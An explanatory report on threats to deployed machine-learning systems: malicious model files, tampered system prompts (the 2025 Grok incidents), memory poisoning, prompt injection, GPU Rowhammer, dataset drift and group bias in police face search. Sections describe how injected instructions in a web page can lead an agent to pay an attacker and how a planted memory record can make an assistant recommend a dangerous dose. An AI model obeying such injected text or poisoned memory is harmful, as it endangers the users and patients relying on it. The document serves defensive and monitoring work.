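Operators who must load a pickle file have two common defences. A scanner looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but misses any that are not on the list or that the file calls indirectly. In one study, two malicious models built for the test got past two leading scanners. A restricted loader is stricter because it allows only functions on a list of safe ones. However, the standard restricted loader blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories the study sampled, and some software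 libraries switch it off so that their models will load.

Kellas and colleagues' own tool uses a library's source code to identify which functions its models legitimately need. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. This is good for security, but an engineer whose harmless model fails to load will be tempted to turn the protection off.

Malicious files have repeatedly turned up on Hugging Face. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. They looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign. According to *nullifAI*, a note on the case by the software foundation CNCF, the files opened a connection that let someone at a fixed internet address control the victim's computer, even though the pickle data was partly broken. Hugging Face removed the files within 24 hours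 of the report, and the scanner's developers improved it to handle broken files.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word under a similar name and added a loading script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The page showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that these figures were almost certainly inflated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. A signature check would have helped, because the impostor could not sign as OpenAI. A weights-only format would not have, because the harmful code was in a separate script.

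These files attacked the computer rather than the model's decisions. At a hospital or water company, an attack on the computer may soon become an attack on the model, because an intruder who controls the computer can also change the model.

### The system prompt and other settings

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every user message. Anyone with permission to edit it can alter all of the chatbot's answers within seconds, without any knowledge of machine learning.

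Elon Musk's company xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service.

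Users noticed the same day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. She concluded that someone had written the response in by hand, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025). The odd replies had largely stopped by Thursday, and someone had deleted the earlier ones. xAI published its explanation late that day, nearly two days after the change.

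xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or publish the altered text, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from the company itself. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish Grok's prompts for public inspection. In an earlier change, in February, an employee had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said that person had not asked anyone for confirmation.

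Publishing the prompt was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that on 7 July 2025 an update to other code that feeds Grok changed its behaviour again, and it posted antisemitic material. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI removed the code, according to KION. The software developer Simon Willison then pointed out that an instruction xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history, which staff updated by hand. A published prompt helps only if it is the one in use. xAI still disclosed more than most companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models.

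The operator can easily correct a prompt by restoring the old text, but noticing the change is harder when the system does not post its answers in public. If someone raised the threshold on a hospital's sepsis model, nurses would see fewer warnings and might welcome the change instead of questioning it. The hash check used for weights works equally well here. The operator stores the hash of the approved prompt and settings and compares it every few minutes with the hash of those in use.

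### Documents and stored memory

Many language-model systems retrieve relevant passages from documents and add them to the model's input before answering. Some also keep a memory of earlier conversations. Anyone who can add text to the documents or the memory, which may include ordinary users, can influence later answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who inserts a false medical record into a hospital assistant's long-term memory. When a doctor later asks about a dose, the model reasons correctly from the false record and recommends a dangerous amount. The system appears to work well for every other patient. Switching to an earlier version of the model would not fix the problem, because the false record would still be in memory.

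The memory store holds evidence of tampering if the operator keeps a log. The paper recommends recording who wrote each entry and what it contained, and letting only trusted processes write to sensitive parts of the memory. It also proposes attaching a list of the entries the model read to each answer. If several bad answers share an entry, that entry is the likely cause, and staff can delete it without changing anything else.

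### Flipping bits in memory chips

While a model runs, its weights usually sit in the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from neighboring rows until a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers had known about the attack on ordinary processors for a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU common in workstations and also available in the cloud.

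One flipped bit was enough to ruin a model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, in which one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent $e$ and ten give the remaining digits $m$:

$$w=(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

Turning the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}=65{,}536$. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything the model computes after it. The team attacked five image-recognition models, trying up to 50 positions in each, which took about half an hour per model. In the worst case for one of them, ResNet50, accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in the last ten bits had almost no effect.

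The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible where a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. The experiment was also run with error-correcting code (ECC) off. ECC stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a flipped one. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, which stopped this attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

That advice held for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a way to hit the target rows much harder, producing 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but with three it can produce a wrong value without reporting an error. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also used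 such errors to take control of the host computer, from which an attacker could change any file, including the model.

Rowhammer leaves evidence in the GPU's count of corrected errors, and a sudden rise may mean that an attack is under way. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), NVIDIA now advises owners to use ECC, isolate the GPU from the computer's main memory, watch the error counts and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers would go further and not share a GPU with strangers at all.

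Both attacks are research demonstrations. An accuracy of 0.02% is easy to notice, and reloading the weights from an intact file repairs the damage, although a hash check on that file would not have detected it. Attacks that are harder to notice are also possible. The *GPUHammer* paper cites earlier work on ordinary processors in which bit flips planted a backdoor, which would not show up in average accuracy.

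### Manipulation through live inputs

An attacker who cannot change any part of the system can still try to fool it through its inputs. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate alterations that make the model give a wrong answer, such as invisible characters inside a word that a filter would otherwise block. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model processes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews that contains hidden instructions to pay the page's creator.

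Neither method changes the model's weights, settings or hash, so there is no damage to the model to undo. Rolling back to an earlier version would help only if that version happened to resist the same input, since the attacker could send it again. Operators instead have to screen inputs and limit the harm they can cause. They can strip out invisible characters, check retrieved text for instructions, and deny the agent any power it does not need, such as making payments without a person's approval.

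Prompt injection can become tampering when a system stores what it reads. If an injected instruction causes an agent to save a false statement in its memory, the manipulation outlasts the conversation. The operator then has to find and delete the entry as well as block the input.

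## Drift away from the conditions of training

A model that passes every hash check can still perform worse over time, because the hospital, network or machinery around it changes while its weights stay the same. Research papers call this dataset shift or concept drift.

### Three things that can change

Let $x$ be an input, such as a patient's test results, and $y$ the right answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis. Training data is a sample of the pairs that occurred at a certain time and place, and two quantities describe how often each pair occurs:

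$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs. $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input. Together they determine $P(y)$, which is how common each answer is overall.

Suppose a water company replaces a pressure sensor that could not register more than 10 bar with one that can. Readings of 11 and 12 bar begin to arrive, so the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, has changed, though a reading of 8 bar still means the same thing. The model was trained on no readings above 10 bar, so it has to extrapolate. It may extrapolate accurately, in which case the change does no harm.

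A wave of influenza changes $P(y)$. Say a model estimates each patient's risk of pneumonia, and the share of patients who have it rises from 5% to 10%. If people with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do people without it, Bayes' theorem multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor:

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.05/0.95}\approx 2.1$$

A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, but the patient's true odds are now about 0.53, a risk of 35%. The model still ranks patients correctly, so the hospital can fix the error by adjusting the scores or the threshold.

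A new family of malware (a group of malicious programs with shared code) can change $P(y\mid x)$, here the probability that a program is malicious given its observed behavior. For example, a detector may have learned that a program that reads and encrypts thousands of files is probably backup software. If criminals then release ransomware that behaves the same way, no adjustment of the detector's scores will separate the two. The inputs may also look normal, in which case the operator discovers the change only when the correct labels arrive.

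Real events usually combine these changes. If the water company's new sensor also reads 3% too high, the readings shift, and a given reading corresponds to a slightly different true value than before.

### Changes in the surrounding software

Much drift comes from changes in the software that supplies a model's inputs, whose developers may not know that the model exists. If they rename the field "temp" to "temperature", the program that feeds the model may find nothing under the old name and fill in a normal value. The model then treats every patient as free of fever, and no error message appears. A change of unit can also go unreported. A blood glucose of 180 milligrams per decilitre is 10 in millimoles per litre, and a model that expects the first unit will treat 10 as a medical emergency.

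Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, warn that even routine updates to a hospital's record system can redefine a model's inputs. In one case from the letter's supplement, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results and vital signs. Its accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers then modified the inputs so that the model worked with both systems.

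A change of coding system can affect many models at once. When American medicine switched to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories jumped or fell by more than 20%, according to insurance claims from over 18 million adults.

Some models depend on details that nobody meant them to use. One that detected hip fractures in X-rays had learned to rely on the make and model of the scanner, so it could have become unreliable when a hospital bought a new one. The way labels are assigned can also change. After new billing codes for sepsis came in, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the death rate among sepsis patients fell. This suggests that hospitals were recording milder cases, not that more people were ill.

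### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, yet missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. The study's counts imply that about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

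Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported, but the cause was not drift over time. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A model can therefore face conditions unlike those it was trained on as soon as a new hospital starts using it.

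The pandemic then changed conditions everywhere. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms above, $P(y\mid x)$ had changed, because fevers were now often caused by a virus.

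*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the rise occurred because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which cut the number of patients by 35% and left those who were sicker. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The number of alerts also grew, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

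The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the extra alerts may have correctly flagged very sick patients, so the counts support the nurses' complaint about volume but do not prove that the model had become less accurate. Michigan's decision was reasonable either way, because staff could not act on that many alerts and their procedures assumed bacterial sepsis. The hospital later turned the model back on and used it until it adopted the successor.

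Epic released that successor in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, which should reduce the mismatch between the place of training and the place of use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and calculated both versions' scores:

| | Original | Successor |
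|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The successor is clearly better but still produces many false alarms. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

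Ordinary drift in hospitals can be much slower than it was in 2020. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. The loss in performance was real but modest for a gap of most of a decade. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

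### How malware detectors age

Malware authors change their programs to escape detection, so detectors age faster than most medical models. Researchers overlooked this for years because they shuffled files from several years together, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. A detector could then be trained on a 2017 program and tested on its 2016 relative, which cannot happen in real use. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that this flaw, along with unrealistic proportions of malware, had inflated published results to as much as 0.99 on the F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms.

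In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 259,230 Android apps. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period in *LAMDA*, with about a million apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) includes a test of EMBER, a widely used detector for Windows programs. None of the detectors was retrained during these tests.

| Study and detector | F1 on familiar or recent files | F1 on later files |
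|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Drebin | 0.85 with all years shuffled | 0.47 when trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2018 |
| Haque and colleagues, LightGBM | 0.97 on 2013–2014, the training period | 0.59 on 2016–2017; 0.47 on 2018–2025 |
| *AsmRAG*, EMBER | 0.948 on June–September 2023 | 0.905 on June–December 2024 |

The errors behind the second row matter more than the score. The detector missed under 2% of malware from its own period, 51% from 2016–2017 and 64% from 2018–2025. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so an analyst who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

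The decline was also uneven, with scores dropping sharply in 2017, recovering somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropping again in 2024. Some of this unevenness may come from the data, because the dataset contains less malware for 2017 and from 2023 on, and F1 falls when malware is scarcer even if the detector is no worse. Scarcity alone does not change the share of malware missed.

A malware detector may perform almost as well after a few weeks as when it was trained. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a year of files, most of them for Windows, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. Its AUC was 0.997. They then removed all malware from the test except that from 75 families that had not appeared in training. The area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure, fell from 0.997 to 0.899. They conclude that detectors cope well with new versions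 of known families and less well with new families. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because this measure falls as malicious files become rarer. Half the files in the full test were malicious, against fewer than 1 in 100 in the test of new families.

The choice of features affects how quickly a detector's performance declines as malware changes. *AsmRAG*'s detector compares a program's low-level code with that of known malware, and its F1 fell by only 1.7 points, while EMBER's fell by 4.3. *AsmRAG* attributes this to new variants keeping the old malicious logic when their surface features change. The platform also matters. *ADAPT* (2025) found that drift did more damage on Android data than on a Windows dataset.

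### Power stations and water works

The operator of a power station cannot use these rates to predict how fast its own model will age. A pump wears out, it runs differently in summer and after a repair, and engineers replace its sensors, but it does not change in order to evade detection. This argument about industrial plant is based on how machines behave, not on field measurements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report mainly about generative AI, describes validated methods for monitoring AI in service as nascent and lists drift detection among the challenges.

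Labels are particularly hard to obtain in this setting. When a model predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, operators have to wait up to a month to learn whether the prediction was right. If engineers repair the generator because of the warning, the operators may never find out.

### When a warning prevents the harm

The same thing happens in hospitals, and it can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients for signs that they are about to deteriorate and raises an alert for 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the other 900. Nurses treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 50 from deteriorating.

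| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Patients without an alert who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 50% | 10% |
| Share of cases caught | 83% | 50% |

The model has not changed, and it has prevented 40 emergencies. An auditor who sees only the records would conclude that nine in ten alerts were false and might switch the model off.

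Retraining on these records makes matters worse, because the new model learns that patients with the warning signs have a 10% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, the nurses no longer give the extra treatment, and 50 of these patients deteriorate instead of 10. The next set of records shows a 50% risk again, and retraining on it brings the alerts back. The model should learn the risk a patient would face without the treatment, but records made while the alerts prompt treatment do not contain it.

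Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to recover it. Let $E$ be the change in the overall rate of harm that the model causes. Then

$$P(\text{harm without the model}\mid\text{alert})=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alert})-\frac{E}{P(\text{alert})}$$

In the example, the model cuts the overall rate from 6% to 2%, so $E=-0.04$, and the formula gives $0.10+0.04/0.10=0.50$, the true figure. The hospital never observes the 6%, so it has to estimate $E$ from how many more patients now get the treatment and how much the treatment helps them. If sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment, and the records do not fully show who was sicker, the estimate will be wrong. The paper tests the method only in simulations, where it worked.

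Hospitals could instead withhold the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and record what happens to them. This gives clean labels, but it denies those patients a warning that might save them. An engineer could more easily accept withholding alerts about a cheap pump that has a spare.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Only the successor's alerts reached staff during the study, so the comparison could have favoured the successor over the original. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed at its historical level, which suggests that the effect was small.

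Malware detectors that retrain on their own confident verdicts can learn from their own mistakes without any human involvement. In *ADAPT*'s tests on one Windows dataset, two such methods did significantly worse than detectors that never retrained, which the paper attributes partly to this "self-poisoning".

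## Bias as unequal error between groups

A model can have clean training data, an unaltered model file and inputs much like its training data, and still make many more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. These extra mistakes have little effect on average accuracy when the group is small. If a group makes up 5% of cases and the model's error rate for it doubles from 10% to 20%, average accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

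### How models come to err unequally

Training reduces the total error over all examples, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the trained model. A face recognition network trained on few faces from one group may give different people in that group such similar templates that two strangers score as a match.

Labels can also introduce bias, because many of them record past human decisions. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a program that selected American patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores, even though race was not an input. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected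 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Police records have a similar problem, because arrests depend on where officers look for crime as well as where it occurs.

A single threshold produces unequal errors when scores run higher for one group. Suppose the software rarely scores two different people from group A above 0.7, but often scores two different people from group B at 0.85 or higher. A threshold of 0.8 would then produce few false matches for A and many for B. An operator who chose that threshold from average results, mostly from A, would not see the problem.

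Poor images also cause errors. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review in which two Scottish watchdogs found that a "sizeable portion" of police images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. Poor images cause bias only if their quality is worse for some groups than for others, for example when a camera's exposure setting loses detail in dark skin.

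An attacker can also create bias on purpose, although the evidence cited here comes from laboratory experiments. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni and colleagues changed the labels on chest X-rays from patients of a chosen sex or age group, so that the trained model missed disease in that group. The model's overall performance barely changed, and the bias persisted on X-rays from other sources. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo designed training records that widened the gap in errors between groups, even without access to the target model. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Chang and colleagues found that models trained to have equal error rates across groups were easier to poison. Such training can give more influence to examples from a small group, including any that an attacker has planted.

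### Measuring bias, and why the measures conflict

For each group $g$, an operator can count true positives ($TP_g$), false positives ($FP_g$), true negatives ($TN_g$) and false negatives ($FN_g$). These counts give the group's false positive rate and its false negative rate, the share of real cases that the model misses:

$$FPR_g=\frac{FP_g}{FP_g+TN_g}\qquad\qquad FNR_g=\frac{FN_g}{FN_g+TP_g}$$

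Calibration concerns what a score means. A model is calibrated for a group if, among members with a score of 0.3, about 30% turn out to be real cases, and likewise for every other score $s$:

$$P(\text{real case}\mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group}=g)=s$$

When a model gives only a yes or no, the nearest equivalent is the share of alerts that are right.

It seems natural to demand that all of these be equal across groups. This is generally impossible when the groups have different base rates. Suppose a hospital's model predicts complications after a risky operation, which affect 500 of 1,000 older patients and 200 of 1,000 younger ones:

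| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 160 |
| False alerts | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The model misses the same share of complications in both groups, and an alert is equally likely to be correct in both. Yet an older patient who will recover normally is four times as likely to get a false alert as a younger one. If the hospital raised the threshold for older patients until their false positive rate was also 5%, the model would miss more of their complications.

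No better choice of thresholds would avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the relation that forces it. If $p_g$ is the group's base rate and $v_g$ the share of its alerts that are right, then

$$FPR_g=\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}\times\frac{1-v_g}{v_g}\times(1-FNR_g)$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for calibrated scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their result doesn't apply if the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes.

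This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

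An operator therefore has to decide which error matters most in its own service. For a police search, it is probably the false positive, which can send officers to an innocent person's home, while for a sepsis warning it is more likely the false negative.

### The UK police face search, 2013 to 2025

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, added face search to the Police National Database in 2013. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person (the probe image), perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained and lists the most similar. The search is retrospective, meaning it happens after the event, not as people walk past a camera. Cognitec built the algorithm, the Home Office provides it, and police forces operate it. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's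 *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Home Office's own tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and received the first findings in March 2024.

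The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the final results for the version in use, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan v5.5. The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets and a reference database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers from each main ethnic group and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

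With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The trouble came when the person was not in the database, so that any match had to be false. The laboratory reports two thresholds:

| Ethnic group | False positives at 0.8 | In 10,000 searches for people not in the database | Missed matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 | 9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 | 2% |
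| Black | 5.5% | 550 | 13% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives for every group, but the software then missed 8% of the people who were in the database, and it missed Black people most often. The impossibility result does not account for the gap in false positives at 0.8, because all of these searches were for people not in the database, so the groups did not differ in base rate.

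The averages for ethnic groups also hide a large difference between men and women. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The differences between ethnic groups are statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain. A rate of 0.04% can represent no more than one or two errors in a test of this size, so one error more or fewer would greatly change the ratio between groups. The rates also cannot predict error rates in service. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while police submit frames from security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database and who may have had nothing to do with the crime, not the unknown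 person in the probe image.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered the threshold raised to a level that substantially reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that the tool had become much less useful. The council reversed its decision the next month. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

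The fall from 56% to 14% means that, in every 10,000 searches, 4,200 fewer gave police a lead. The figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. Some were probably real suspects, because blurred images lower the scores of correct matches too. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 removed all the false positives and kept 92% of the correct matches, but that result may not hold for blurred images. To measure the loss, the council would have needed to follow up a sample of the leads and count the correct ones. The published accounts give no such count.

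The Home Office minister Sarah Jones later set out the rest of the timetable in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication. The Home Office published it on 4 December.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the problem only a week earlier. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversed decision a few days later.

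Neither the Home Office nor the police council would tell them which threshold was in use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory measured 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police's threshold must have been below 0.9.

### The replacement and the 2026 inspection

By the time it published the results, the Home Office had bought a replacement, Idemia's MBSS algorithm. The laboratory also tested MBSS. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test states that at some settings MBSS is highly accurate, with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and produced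 no false positives for any group.

This result is much better than Cognitec's, and it shows that police can find suspects without accepting large differences between groups. It does not prove that the differences will stay at zero in service. If a group accounts for 1,000 searches and none of them produces a false positive, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Differences may also appear only with worse photographs or a larger database. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for each one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

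Police might have reduced the bias sooner by updating their software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 was several releases behind the current version, 5.9. Cognitec said later versions had greatly reduced the bias, but the laboratory tested only 5.5.

The Home Office planned an operational trial of Idemia's algorithm for early 2026. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, a member of Parliament was still asking when police forces would get it. The government had also asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police in England and Wales, to examine retrospective face searches and find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

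The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026, a week after the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) confirmed plans for a law on facial recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched.

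The inspectors' finding about bias suggests that police were still using Cognitec's algorithm during the inspection, because Idemia's had shown no such difference. This evidence is not conclusive, since Idemia's algorithm might behave differently on real images, and it does not establish which algorithm police use in December 2026. The Home Office gives no date for the switch in the statements cited here.

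Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and CaraComp reports that 74% returned at least one possible match. In 2024, that share was 56% before the threshold was raised and 14% afterwards. If the counts are comparable, police were using a low threshold or none.

### The argument over human review

Throughout this period, the Home Office and police relied on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces by eye. The result counts as intelligence, not evidence, so officers are supposed to find something else linking the person to the crime before they act. After the laboratory's findings, police reissued their training and guidance to stress these rules.

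There is a reasonable case for a low threshold, which lets officers consider real suspects whose photographs are too poor to score highly. The software only proposes candidates, and a false one does no harm if an officer rejects it. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its error rates do not measure wrongful arrests. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police council, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

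Critics reply that the reviewers' task is harder than it sounds. A search of 19 million photographs finds the people who look most like the suspect, so the wrong candidates are lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015), participants reviewed lists of candidates that face recognition software had picked from a passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Unlike these participants, police can also check alibis and other evidence, but the result shows that comparing faces carefully is a weak safeguard by itself.

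The inspectorate found that some investigators skipped the other checks. Some did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Pete Fussey, a professor and former police adviser on facial recognition, said that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but that the report showed investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question.

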